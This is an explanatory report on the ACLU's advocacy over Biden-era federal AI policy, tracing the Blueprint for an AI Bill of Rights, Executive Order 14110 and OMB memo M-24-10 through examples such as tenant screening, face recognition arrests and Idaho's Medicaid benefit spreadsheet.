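# The ACLU on Federal AI Policy under Biden: the AI Bill of Rights, Executive Order 14110 and the OMB Memo

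## The 2022 Blueprint and the ACLU's demand for binding rules

Between October 2022 and March 2024, President Joe Biden's administration issued three documents on artificial intelligence (AI) and civil rights. The first was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), in which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set out how companies and governments should design and use automated systems. Executive Order 14110 followed on October 30, 2023. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memos bind federal agencies, issued memo M-24-10 on the agencies' own use of AI. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed each document, asked for binding and enforceable rules, and objected to exemptions for national security and law enforcement. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memo that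 April.

The ACLU is a nonprofit that has defended the rights guaranteed by the Constitution and federal law since 1920, mostly through lawsuits and lobbying. Its interest in AI grew out of its work on discrimination and surveillance. In July 2021, Olga Akselrod, a senior staff attorney in its Racial Justice Program, argued that people build and use AI tools in institutions with a long record of discrimination. She said bias can enter through the outcome a tool is meant to predict, the data it learns from, or the way an employer or landlord uses it. One of her examples was tenant screening programs, which draw on eviction and criminal records. These records reflect old racial disparities and contain many errors, so landlords turn away people who could have paid the rent.

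### What each kind of document can do

Much of the ACLU's argument with the White House was about legal force, which varies considerably among the four kinds of federal document in this history.

| Document | Who must obey it | Can a harmed person sue under it? | Who can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White paper (the Blueprint) | Nobody | No | Any administration, by ignoring it |
| Executive order (14110) | The executive agencies it covers | No | Any later president, with a new order |
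| OMB memo (M-24-10) | The federal agencies it covers | Ordinarily no | OMB, with a new memo |
| Statute | Whomever Congress names, including companies and states | Only if Congress allows it | Congress, with a new statute |

Courts can also strike down an order, a memo or a statute that conflicts with higher law.

The entry on suing under the executive order is based on Section 13(c) of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its staff. An official who ignored the order would have had to answer to the president, but anyone harmed by an agency's algorithm would have needed another law to sue under. Section 3(a) narrows the order further because its definition of "agency" leaves out the independent regulatory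 agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices.

The OMB memo is based on two statutes. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on how agencies buy and use AI, including best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory bias. The ACLU's *Recommendations to the Interagency Policy Committee on AI and Equity* (2022), a July memo from a coalition of civil rights and technology groups, notes that the Act also required OMB to consult the public and update the guidance at least every two years, and required agencies to publish their plans for following it. Eighteen months after the Act became law, the coalition could not tell whether OMB had made any progress. The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. A president can have OMB rewrite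 its memo but cannot cancel the statutory duty to issue one. Neither statute lets a harmed person sue for damages.

### The Blueprint

The ACLU was pressing the White House science office well before the Blueprint appeared. On July 13, 2021, it sent the office its *Letter to White House OSTP on Centering Civil Rights in AI Policy* (2021), together with the research and advocacy group Upturn, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and about two dozen other organizations. The letter came with three memos to federal agencies, on housing, hiring and financial services. Akselrod summed up the complaint by saying that Biden had promised to put racial equity at the center of federal policy, but his emerging AI priorities did not reflect that promise.

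That October the science office announced that it would draft a bill of rights for AI, and it asked the public about biometric technologies, which identify or assess people from their faces, voices or other bodily traits. The ACLU's reply (2022) contained much of what it would ask for over the next two years. The ACLU wanted a moratorium on federal use of face recognition for as long as the technology remained biased and Congress had not authorized specific uses with safeguards. It described three Black men in Michigan and New Jersey who had been jailed after police relied on false matches. It also objected to ID.me, a company that checked benefit claimants' identities by comparing a selfie with an identity document. At least 27 state unemployment agencies had contracts with ID.me, and many agencies offered no in-person alternative. The ACLU also wanted regular discrimination audits of private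 companies in fields that civil rights law covers, with the results made public.

In May 2022, ACLU staff and Carnegie Mellon University researchers spoke with the science office about algorithms in child welfare, according to WRAL TechWire. In its first years, a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory neglect investigations.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the finished Blueprint on October 4, 2022. It applies to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, their opportunities, or their access to critical services, whether or not the system uses machine learning. Its five principles are:

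- Safe and effective systems. Developers should consult the people a system will affect, test it before release and monitor it afterwards, and they should be prepared not to release it at all.
- Protection from algorithmic discrimination. Developers and users should check for disparities between groups, reduce them, and publish the results whenever possible.
- Data privacy. A system should collect only the data that its context strictly requires, and its operators should seek permission where they can.
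- Notice and explanation. People should know that a system is in use and why it produced the result that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback. People should be able to opt out "where appropriate" and to reach a person who can correct mistakes.

The office stated in the legal disclaimer at the front of the Blueprint that the document is non-binding and is not government policy. The principles do not limit any lawful activity of law enforcement, national security or intelligence agencies, and police may withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. The office called for alternative safeguards for defense and national security, including "certain law enforcement and homeland security activities." These safeguards would fall under existing policies, such as the ethics principles of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and the Blueprint could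 inform that work "where feasible."

Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights* described this as a carve-out for law enforcement and a missed opportunity. That description is slightly too strong, because the science office's appendix lists predictive policing, criminal risk assessments, license plate readers and real-time face recognition among the systems the principles should apply to. The Blueprint therefore covers policing, but it lets police depart from any principle that interferes with lawful work, which in practice leaves them about as free as a formal exemption would.

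### Three reactions

The ACLU responded the same day through ReNika Moore, the director of its Racial Justice Program, who commended the administration and called the Blueprint an important step. She urged the administration to use "all levers available" to turn the principles into enforcement, regulation and oversight. She considered it equally important that the protections have no loopholes or carve-outs. She wanted them to cover policing and national security because, she said, the harms there are well documented and fall hardest on marginalized groups, and people's liberty is routinely at stake. Two weeks later the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2022) published a collection of favorable reactions to the Blueprint that included Moore's praise but left out both of her demands.

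The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, worried instead that policymakers would turn some of the recommendations into rules. In a statement that WRAL TechWire printed in full, Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber's Technology Engagement Center warned that this could "handcuff" American competitiveness. He objected most to the definition of an automated system, which he thought was broad enough to put basic computing under the same oversight as complex decision systems. The Chamber preferred voluntary frameworks like the one then being developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

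Crenshaw had a point about the definition, which covers almost any software that helps someone make a decision, but he left out the other half of the test. The Blueprint covers a spreadsheet only if it can meaningfully affect someone's rights, opportunities or access to services. If a benefits office uses a spreadsheet to cut off payments, the simplicity of the software hardly seems to excuse the result. The Chamber and the ACLU agreed that the Blueprint was not yet binding but disagreed about whether it should be.

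The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, thought even binding principles would be insufficient. Its director, Albert Fox Cahn, wanted bans on the most invasive technologies, and S.T.O.P. (2022) argued that the Blueprint normalized biased surveillance by endorsing AI for police use. "Endorsing" is too strong, since the science office only declined to restrict lawful policing. But the worry is reasonable, because anyone who lists good practices for face recognition is assuming that the police will keep using it. The ACLU's position on face recognition was closer to Fox Cahn's than its October 4 statement suggests. In January, it had told the same office that government agencies should not deploy the technology.

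### The letter to Vice President Harris

By the summer of 2023 the White House was preparing an executive order on AI, which gave the ACLU a chance to ask for something stronger than a white paper. On August 3 the ACLU sent Vice President Kamala Harris *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), which opened with harms in four areas.

The ACLU argued that tenant screening programs make errors that disproportionately affect Black and Latino applicants, who seldom learn what went wrong. It cited a federal ruling in Connecticut from two weeks earlier. The applicant's rejection letter in that case gave the screening company's report as the only reason, and the court held the company liable for willfully failing to provide a way to request a consumer report.

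On hiring, the ACLU wrote that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies used AI "or other automated systems" to screen candidates. That figure includes simple filtering software, so it gives little indication of how many firms used machine learning. More importantly, the ACLU claimed that a tool can still discriminate after race or sex is removed from its inputs, because it can pick up other traits correlated with them.

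The ACLU counted at least five Black men whom police had wrongfully arrested after false face recognition matches. It also objected to programs that predict crime from arrest data, because the data partly reflects where police choose to look.

On national security, the ACLU cited secrecy rather than named victims. It pointed out that agencies were bringing AI into decisions about surveillance, watchlists and lethal force while the public knew almost nothing about the systems or their safeguards. That is a good argument for disclosure, but it cannot show how often the systems do harm, and the secrecy makes such evidence hard to get.

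The ACLU mainly asked for the order to make the Blueprint's principles binding on federal agencies whenever they develop, buy, fund, use or regulate AI. It wanted the principles to cover law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and also the private sector. A president cannot write a new civil rights law by executive order, so the ACLU proposed four measures that rely on powers Congress had already granted.

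The ACLU's first demand was for the agencies that already police discrimination in jobs, credit, housing and education to each draw up a plan for investigating discriminatory AI. The Justice Department had shown that such enforcement was possible in 2022, when it settled a housing discrimination suit over how Meta's algorithms targeted advertisements. The ACLU complained that many other agencies had not made such cases a priority or adapted their methods to systems that are hard to inspect.

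The same agencies would use guidance and standards to tell companies what existing law requires and to set a baseline for audits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal bans on job discrimination, had issued such guidance on hiring tools in 2022 and 2023.

The ACLU wanted the government to use its procurement and spending power to set binding rules for its own AI systems. It cited the AI in Government Act and asked that OMB's coming guidance require audits and impact assessments, which are written comparisons of a system's expected benefits and risks. It wanted the same conditions on state and local programs that receive federal money.

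The remaining tool was research and transparency. Agencies would study how government and business use AI and publish their findings. The EEOC would do this under its power to make technical studies, and the FTC under its power to examine whole industries.

Of the four levers, procurement gave a president the most control, because the government can set terms for what it buys and, within limits, for what it funds. The other three depend on how actively each agency chooses to use them, and the order's directives did not apply to the FTC once Biden's staff had settled on the definition of "agency" in section 3(a).

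### What the rules should require

The ACLU wanted AI systems audited throughout their lives, from development to retirement, in consultation with the communities they affect. Auditors would look for discrimination and for "less discriminatory alternatives," a term from disparate impact law.

An employer can violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 without meaning to discriminate. A hiring practice has a disparate impact if it screens out a protected group at a markedly higher rate than others. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, an applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that would meet the employer's needs with a smaller gap between groups, but that the employer refuses to adopt.

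Here is an invented example. A company uses a screening tool on 400 applicants, 200 from group A and 200 from group B.

| Invented figures | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A applicants who pass | 100 of 200 (50%) | 86 of 200 (43%) |
| Group B applicants who pass | 60 of 200 (30%) | 74 of 200 (37%) |
| Group B's rate divided by group A's | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Good workers among the 160 who pass | 120 | 120 |

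Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so Tool 1 would attract attention and Tool 2 probably would not. The tools are equally accurate for the company's purposes because each passes 160 people, 120 of whom would do the job well, so a company that knows about Tool 2 has no business reason to keep Tool 1.

In a lawsuit, the rejected applicant has to find Tool 2, but usually cannot see the model or try out variations on it. The ACLU's proposal would instead have the developer or employer search for it before anyone loses a job. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had made a similar recommendation in the Blueprint, that designers evaluate several models and pick the one with the least adverse impact. The ACLU wanted agencies to require or at least encourage this search in the industries they regulate, and OMB to require it of federal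 agencies.

The example is also easier than most real cases. If Tool 2 found 115 good workers instead of 120, the company and the applicants could disagree about which tool to use, and the ACLU did not specify how much accuracy an employer should give up. Calculating the ratio also requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Upturn (2023) addressed that problem in its own letter to the White House four days later, asking that the order direct agencies to consider rules or guidance under which companies would collect and protect demographic data for testing.

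The ACLU went further than the science office on systems that fail their audits. The Blueprint advises reconsidering the use of a system if its disparities cannot be adequately reduced. The ACLU wrote that agencies and companies should not adopt systems with a particularly high risk of discrimination, especially where fundamental rights are involved, and should shut down any already in use. The ACLU left the exact threshold to the agencies.

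Notice tells individuals that an automated system is in use, and recourse lets them challenge the result. Recourse depends on notice, because a tenant who never learns that a program rejected her cannot appeal. In its comments on biometrics, the ACLU had spelled out what this would involve for benefit claimants: a plain-language explanation of any denial and the steps to correct it, an easy way to submit other evidence of identity, and a reliable appeal.

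An opt-out lets a person have a human make the decision in the first place, rather than appeal an automated one afterward. In the Blueprint, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy cited Colorado, which required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone and offered no ready human alternative. Many people could not get their benefits. The office nevertheless limited the opt-out to cases "where appropriate," which depends on what people can reasonably expect in a given setting. The ACLU used no such qualifier in its letter to Harris. It asked agencies to set standards for opt-outs in the industries they regulate, and it asked OMB to guarantee access to alternatives in federal programs. The letter did not list the decisions that must come with an opt-out, and for some decisions an opt-out makes little sense. For example, a person whom the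 police are trying to identify from security footage cannot opt out of the search. The ACLU had asked for a moratorium on the technology used in such searches.

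## The 2023 executive order and the ACLU's comments on the draft OMB memo

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 about three months after the ACLU's letter to Harris. Most of the order's civil rights provisions are in section 7, which covers criminal justice, public benefits, and discrimination in the wider economy.

The order gave the Attorney General 90 days to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices to discuss how to use their powers against algorithmic discrimination. It also gave him a year to report to the president on AI in sentencing, bail, parole, police surveillance, crime forecasting and forensic analysis. The report had to identify where AI could make police work more efficient and accurate and recommend safeguards and limits, but these provisions did not require any police force to stop using an AI tool.

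Biden told the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, to publish a plan for how states and localities use algorithms in its benefit programs. The plan would promote notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials, and appeals to human reviewers. The Department of Agriculture had to issue similar guidance for the benefits it administers. The housing department had to issue guidance on tenant screening and on algorithms that target housing advertisements, and the Labor Department had to issue guidance on discrimination in federal contractors' hiring. Biden only encouraged the independent regulators of consumer and housing finance to consider making companies check their lending models for bias.

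Section 10.1(b) gave OMB 150 days to issue its memo. OMB had to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, drawing "where appropriate" on the Blueprint. The order's list of practices included public consultation, checks on data quality and disparate impact, notice, monitoring, and human review of adverse decisions, but not an opt-out.

| What the ACLU had asked for in August | What the order contained |
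| --- | --- |
| A plan from each civil rights agency for investigating discriminatory AI | A meeting of civil rights offices and a duty on the Attorney General to coordinate and support enforcement |
| Guidance and standards for companies | Guidance on tenant screening, housing advertisements and contractors' hiring |
| Binding conditions on federal purchasing and funding | Minimum practices for federal agencies and a way to align their contracts; a plan and guidance for state benefits programs |
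| Studies of government and business use | A report on criminal justice and fuller inventories of agencies' AI; no study of private employers in section 7 |

The ACLU therefore got most of what it wanted on the government's own AI and much less on the programs the government pays for.

Other groups disagreed about whether the order went too far. In Roll Call's *Dueling interests ask if Biden goes too far on AI*, Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber of Commerce welcomed the order but feared that regulators such as the FTC would use it to justify exceeding their authority. Caitlin Seeley George of the digital rights group Fight for the Future feared that agencies would do the bare minimum and leave the order "toothless." Biden had only encouraged the FTC and the two finance regulators to consider using powers they already had, although Roll Call reported that he had directed them to write rules on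 bias. On this point, Seeley George's worry fits the order's text better.

### How the draft memo would have worked

OMB published a draft of its memo on November 1, two days after the order. OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) gave the public until December 5 to reply.

The draft memo was *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by OMB's director, Shalanda Young. An agency would first have to decide whether a system was AI. Young took her definition from a 2018 defense law, which includes any set of techniques designed to "approximate a cognitive task." She added that technical complexity was irrelevant, but she excluded systems whose behavior is "defined only by human-defined rules."

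The agency would then ask whether the AI was rights-impacting, meaning its output served as a basis for a decision or action with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's rights, opportunities or access to services. Young listed eleven groups of uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting, including police face matching, asylum decisions, tenant screening, child welfare and government benefits. An agency's chief AI officer could overturn the presumption with a documented risk assessment, but had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

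Agencies had until August 1, 2024 to apply the minimum practices to rights-impacting AI, or else stop using it. Before using a system, an agency had to:

- complete an impact assessment;
- test the system in conditions close to those of actual use;
- have officials who did not help develop it review the results;
- look for disparities between groups and address them;
- consult the people it would affect, as far as practicable.

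Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, review it at least once a year, and tell people when AI had meaningfully influenced a decision against them. It also had to offer an appeal to a human and, where practicable, an opt-out. AI that affected only safety, such as software controlling a dam, had fewer requirements.

The ACLU (2023) sent OMB 26 pages of comments on December 5, one of 208 submissions according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The ACLU supported much of the draft and devoted a good part of its comments to asking OMB not to weaken it, as did the Leadership Conference (2023).

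### Police, simple tools and federal money

The ACLU wanted OMB to name law enforcement and immigration agencies in the memo. Young's definition of an agency already included every executive department, so it covered the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The ACLU feared that police would interpret two exceptions so broadly that little of the rule would still apply. One let agencies leave "sensitive law enforcement" information out of the public use case inventory, their yearly list of AI uses. The other let them delay telling people under investigation that AI was involved.

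The ACLU had reasons to distrust the agencies. The Government Accountability Office had found that all seven law enforcement agencies it reviewed in the two departments began using face recognition without requiring training. Four had no civil rights policies specific to the technology. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used a risk score since 2012 to help decide whom to detain, and the researcher Robert Koulish found that it rated people a medium or high flight risk 94.6 percent of the time.

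Still, naming the agencies would have changed little. Young's list of presumed uses already had separate groups for policing and immigration, and emphasizing the agencies would not have narrowed either exception. The ACLU's separate request that agencies report each use of such exceptions to OMB would have had more effect.

The ACLU also asked OMB to confirm that simple statistical tools count as AI. Its federal example was PATTERN, a risk score the Justice Department developed to inform decisions about programs and release for people in federal prisons. Staff can calculate a score on paper by adding whole numbers for about a dozen facts about a person, but PATTERN's developers used machine learning to build it, so its rules are not purely human-defined. The ACLU wanted OMB to say so, and to delete the exclusion for human-defined rules if it would leave such tools out.

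The ACLU's largest request was to extend the memo to state and local programs that receive federal money. In Scott County, Virginia, cameras with face recognition scanned passersby for people barred from public housing. The ACLU linked such surveillance to federal crime-fighting grants that local housing authorities receive. Justice Department grants also help local police buy license plate readers and predictive policing software. The draft would have required a federal agency to test such a tool before using it, but would have let the agency fund a county's use of the same tool without testing.

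### Idaho's Medicaid spreadsheet

The ACLU's main example of both gaps came from Idaho. The state set Medicaid benefits with an automated system that sometimes cut them by more than 30 percent without explanation. The ACLU of Idaho sued on behalf of adults with developmental disabilities in K.W. v. Armstrong, as bdpatoday's *First-ever ACLU congressional testimony on artificial intelligence highlights secret algorithms* (2023) recounts. In *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023), a lawyer on the case told a Senate committee that the families could see the algorithms only because they went to court.

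The state and its vendor had claimed that the system was a trade secret. It turned out to be a fairly basic Microsoft Excel spreadsheet that computed each person's benefits in hidden cells. State officials could not explain its results. The ACLU quoted testimony that staff had "just brainstormed" the underlying models and had never validated or audited them.

It is unclear whether the spreadsheet would have counted as AI under the draft. Its simplicity did not rule it out, because Young had made complexity irrelevant, and estimating how much care someone needs is arguably a cognitive task. It would probably have counted if staff had estimated the formulas from data, but if they had made the formulas up, an agency could have called them human-defined rules and ignored the memo. This is perverse, because a formula with no evidence behind it needs more checking than one fitted to data.

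The ACLU suggested defining covered systems by their inputs, their outputs and the tasks they support. That would solve the Idaho problem, but it could also cover every benefits formula that a legislature writes into law, and an AI office isn't a natural place to review those. A narrower definition would cover any automated calculation that an agency devised itself and that affects someone's rights.

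The second obstacle was that Idaho is not a federal agency. Young's draft applied to AI developed, used or bought by federal agencies or on their behalf, and the ACLU read it as excluding state programs, even those the federal government helps fund. The Health and Human Services plan under Biden's order would at least have addressed Idaho's system, but a plan to "promote" notice and appeals does not require a state to provide them.

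OMB could not close this gap simply by redefining "agency." To bind Idaho, a federal department would have to put conditions on the state's funding, and it would need legal authority to do that. The ACLU seems to have recognized the difficulty. It suggested that chief AI officers survey state uses of AI, issue guidance, and review their agencies' power to write rules. It also proposed that OMB name particular funded programs that should follow the memo.

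If a federal agency had used the same spreadsheet and accepted that it was AI, the minimum practices would have applied, because benefits decisions were on the list of presumed uses. The impact assessment would probably have caught the fault first. The agency would have had to document where its data came from, why the data suited the task, and how it measured and limited errors. Staff who had never validated their formulas could not have answered the last question honestly. Testing on real cases could then have shown whether the budgets matched people's needs before anyone lost care.

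Notice would have come too late to prevent the first cuts. People also might not have learned why their benefits fell, because Young only "strongly encouraged" agencies to explain their decisions.

### Which uses count as rights-impacting

The ACLU asked OMB to keep the broad definition of rights-impacting AI and to maintain or expand the list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting. It argued that if an agency wrongly classifies a system as harmless, the people affected by the system lose their protections and may never find out. A presumption requires the agency to give its reasons before it treats a listed use as harmless.

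Software companies wanted a narrower rule. In *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023), SIIA, a trade group for nearly 400 companies, argued that OMB was treating "virtually all applications as high-risk." It considered the draft broader than the European Union's AI Act, which was still being negotiated. It pointed out that using face recognition to verify a traveler's identity is less risky than many other uses on the immigration list, and warned that heavy requirements could keep agencies from adopting tools that would help underserved communities.

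"Virtually all" is an exaggeration, because an agency that used AI to sort its internal email or forecast its electricity bills would rarely affect anyone's rights significantly. The comparison with Europe is also weaker than it looks, because the AI Act was meant to regulate private companies as well, while OMB was setting rules for the government's own conduct. But SIIA was right that the draft applied the same practices to some listed uses, such as plagiarism detection, as to much more serious ones, such as asylum decisions.

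SIIA also found a flaw in the drafting. Young's definition referred to AI whose output "serves as a basis for" a decision, while her list referred to AI that would "control or meaningfully influence" an outcome. Agencies could not tell whether the second phrase widened or narrowed the first.

SIIA and the ACLU disagreed more sharply about AI that informs a decision without making it. SIIA wanted to exclude systems that are "incidental or accessory" to a decision. The ACLU wanted to include them, and gave the example of software that colleges use to score students' chances of success. Some versions used race as an important predictor. Academic advisers still made their own decisions, but a low score could shape their first impression of a student.

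The ACLU had the better argument here. Agencies could describe almost any score as accessory as long as an official signed the final decision. The draft would already have excluded SIIA's reasonable cases, such as a program that checks the spelling in a denial letter, because such programs do not meaningfully influence the outcome.

SIIA suggested covering decisions to deny people access to benefits but not decisions to grant it. This would be hard to apply, since the same tool makes both kinds of decision and an agency cannot know in advance which applicants it will reject.

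### Testing and independent review

The ACLU endorsed the draft's sequence of impact assessment, real-world testing and independent review, and its requirement that agencies stop using AI whose risks are too high. It also wanted agencies to publish the paperwork, not just have it ready for OMB.

Its best evidence for real-world testing was the child welfare tool in Allegheny County. The tool's score was meant to help call screeners decide which reports of neglect to investigate. But it predicted whether the county would remove a child from home within two years, not whether anyone had abused or neglected the child. In a later study, screeners said some children enter foster care without any concern about abuse, while others with real problems never do.

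A laboratory test could easily have missed this. The score might have looked accurate if the developers had checked it against the county's removal records, because it was built to predict those records. The people using the tool could see that it was predicting the wrong thing. The developers had acknowledged the problem, and ethicists who evaluated the tool thought that the investigation after each referral would reduce it, but even families who are cleared have to go through an investigation.

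The case also bears on SIIA's objection to examining training data. SIIA argued that agencies learn more from performance tests than from training data, that they would often lack access to the data, and that companies treat their datasets as trade secrets. It proposed giving agencies a summary instead. That is sensible for many products, and Young's draft already accepted a sufficient description when an agency could not get the data. But the description has to include what the system is built to predict, or an agency could repeat Allegheny's mistake and still pass every test. Idaho's experience is also a reason to be wary of trade secret claims.

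SIIA called independent evaluation "extremely burdensome" and preferred self-assessment for most systems. But the review Young asked for was neither very burdensome nor very independent. The agency's own chief AI officer or another office in the same agency could do it, mainly by reading the impact assessment and the test results.

The ACLU cited a company's lending model that set higher interest rates and fees for borrowers who had attended historically Black colleges, because it grouped colleges by their students' average test scores. An outside organization discovered the disparity, and the ACLU concluded that testing by an independent entity had been "critical." Yet the ACLU praised the draft memo's internal review without asking OMB to require outside reviewers.

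### Waivers and other ways out

A chief AI officer could waive one or more minimum practices for a system. The officer had to find in writing that a practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The waiver would last as long as the agency used the system, although the officer had to reconsider it after significant changes. The agency had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

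The ACLU asked OMB to define these grounds and give examples. At a minimum, it wanted OMB to state that the ordinary difficulty of shutting down a harmful system is not an unacceptable impediment. It also suggested that decisions to exempt a system should have expiry dates and be reviewed by the agency's oversight board, its civil rights officials or OMB.

The ACLU did not mention another reason for outside review. Young made the same officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency and for deciding when to waive its safeguards. An officer under pressure to deliver a project would also judge whether the rules were delaying it.

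Waivers left a record, but agencies could also avoid the rules without telling OMB, by deciding that a system was not AI, that it was a national security system, or that information about it was too sensitive to publish. The ACLU wanted agencies to report these decisions too, with their reasons and evidence. It conceded that reporting every piece of software an agency considers not to be AI would overwhelm everyone, and asked OMB to specify which borderline cases to report. This was probably the most useful change it proposed, since it would have taken agencies little effort and shown OMB where they were avoiding the rules.

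SIIA, by contrast, suggested making some practices recommended rather than required, depending on the risk of each use, so that agencies could skip them without a waiver. That would save effort on minor systems, but agencies would judge the risk themselves, and no one outside would see their mistakes.

### Notice, explanation and consultation

The draft required agencies to publish a plain-language entry in the use case inventory and notify people harmed by AI-influenced decisions. The ACLU wanted OMB to consider requiring individual notice before any use of rights-impacting AI, unless the agency could show that this was impracticable. A disabled job applicant, for example, needs to know about an automated test in time to request an accommodation, and notice after a rejection is much less useful to her.

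SIIA objected that notice could compromise open investigations and help people commit fraud. Young had already dealt with most of the first problem by letting agencies delay notice during an active investigation. An agency has good reason not to reveal which patterns trigger a fraud alert, but it can still tell someone that software flagged her claim and let her prove the claim is genuine.

The ACLU argued that explanations should be mandatory and based this argument on *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). In that case, the Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments, and that the decision-maker should state the reasons and the evidence. The ACLU saw no reason for a different rule when AI makes the decision.

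This argument is strong for benefits cases like Idaho's, where the Constitution already requires a reason and a mandatory rule would let people get one without suing. It is weaker for the rest of the list. *Goldberg* does not show, for instance, that police must explain every license plate scan. Young also noted that exact explanations of AI decisions are often technically impossible, and she suggested describing the data and the general design of the system instead. An agency could do that even for a complicated model, so OMB could have required at least that much.

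The ACLU wanted agencies to seek feedback before adopting a system and while using it, and to publish the feedback and their responses. It criticized a 2019 study of a child welfare algorithm in which only 18 of 95 workshop participants came from families that the authorities had investigated. Most of the others worked for or with the agency. Participants worried about bias and about families' inability to dispute a score, but the researchers mostly recommended presenting the tool better. SIIA supported consultation but thought it impractical during design, because private companies build many of these tools before any agency decides to buy them. Its objection to the timing is fair, but an agency can still consult people before it signs the contract.

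The ACLU also wanted bias checks to go beyond the groups that federal civil rights law protects, to include people disadvantaged by their source of income, education or criminal record. Agencies would have to reduce such disparities unless they were relevant to the system's purpose. A criminal record is plainly relevant to a tool like PATTERN, so with this exception the ACLU's rule would mainly affect areas such as benefits and hiring.

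In its August letter, the ACLU asked OMB to guarantee human alternatives in federal programs. Young partly met this request by requiring an opt-out where people reasonably expect an alternative or where the lack of one would limit access or cause unwarranted harm. The ACLU made no separate argument about opt-outs in its December comments, while SIIA asked OMB to restrict them in fraud detection and law enforcement.

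## The final OMB memo of March 2024 and what became of its safeguards

Young issued the final memo, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. It applied to nearly every federal agency, including independent regulators such as the FTC, which Biden's order had left out. It did not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices. The other agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply the practices to their rights-impacting AI or stop using it. OMB had moved that deadline back four months because many commenters thought the draft's deadline was too soon.

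### How the memo worked for one system

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs used a model, similar in purpose to Idaho's Medicaid spreadsheet, to estimate how many hours of home care each disabled veteran needs.

The department first has to classify the model. If staff fitted it to past cases, it counts as AI, however simple it is. Young's list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting includes decisions about access to critical government services, so the department has to treat the model as rights-impacting unless its chief AI officer overturns the presumption. If the officer does so, the final memo requires the officer to recertify that decision every year and the department to publish a summary of the reasons.

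The department then writes an impact assessment describing the model's purpose and its expected benefit, with numbers where possible. The assessment also covers who could be harmed, how the model or its users might fail, and whether the data suits the task. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the department should not use the model. In a footnote, Young advised agencies to predict something that they can measure reliably and that represents the outcome they want. Allegheny County's tool would not have met that standard, because it predicted removals rather than neglect.

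The draft also asked agencies how they measured and limited errors, a question Idaho's staff could not have answered honestly. The final memo asks, more vaguely, how the agency or its vendor dealt with gaps and shortcomings in the data.

Next, the department tests the model in conditions as close as possible to real use. If the vendor won't share the code, staff can run sample cases through the model and study the results. Staff also compare its performance across demographic groups and consult veterans, for example through hearings or a request for public comment. If they cannot adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, the department must stop using the model for decisions. An office that did not help develop the model reviews the assessment and the test results.

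Once the model is running, the department monitors it and repeats the real-world test at least once a year. It also trains staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion and ignore contrary evidence.

The department should tell a veteran who applies for care that it uses the model and, where feasible, do so before the model affects her case. If the model leads to a cut in her hours, she gets a second notice with a way to contact the department and information about any right to appeal. Where practicable, a human reconsiders her case, and she can opt out of the model and have a human set her hours from the start.

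If the department cannot finish all this by December 1, it has to stop using the model unless it gets an extension or a waiver. It must ask OMB for an extension by October 15. An extension lasts up to one year and cannot be renewed. The chief AI officer can grant a waiver without asking OMB, on the same two grounds as in the draft.

One commenter doubted that federal law let OMB order agencies to stop using noncompliant AI, but OMB maintained that it did. Other commenters wanted OMB to make agencies' budgets depend on compliance. OMB declined to commit to that and said it had other ways to oversee agencies.

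### What changed from the draft

| Issue | Draft, November 2023 | What the ACLU wanted | Final memo, March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of rights-impacting AI | Output is "a basis" for a decision affecting an individual or community | A broad definition | Output is "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific individual or entity |
| Waivers | Report to OMB within 30 days | Defined grounds, expiry dates and review by others | Same grounds and report, plus yearly certification and a public summary |
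| Timing of notice | When AI meaningfully influences a decision, where practicable | Before use, unless impracticable | Timely notice to people using the service, before the AI acts if feasible; another after an adverse decision |
| Explanations | Strongly encouraged | Mandatory | Mandatory only where other rules already require them |
| Opt-outs | Required where people reasonably expect a human alternative or would suffer without one | Guaranteed access to alternatives in federal programs | Required where practicable, but not for AI used solely against fraud or cyberattacks or in criminal investigations |
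| State and local programs with federal money | Not covered, as the ACLU read it | Covered | Not covered; agencies encouraged to consider the practices when they set funding criteria |
| Sensitive law enforcement information | Agencies may leave it out of public inventories | A report to OMB on each use of the exception | Agencies may leave it out but must publish yearly totals |

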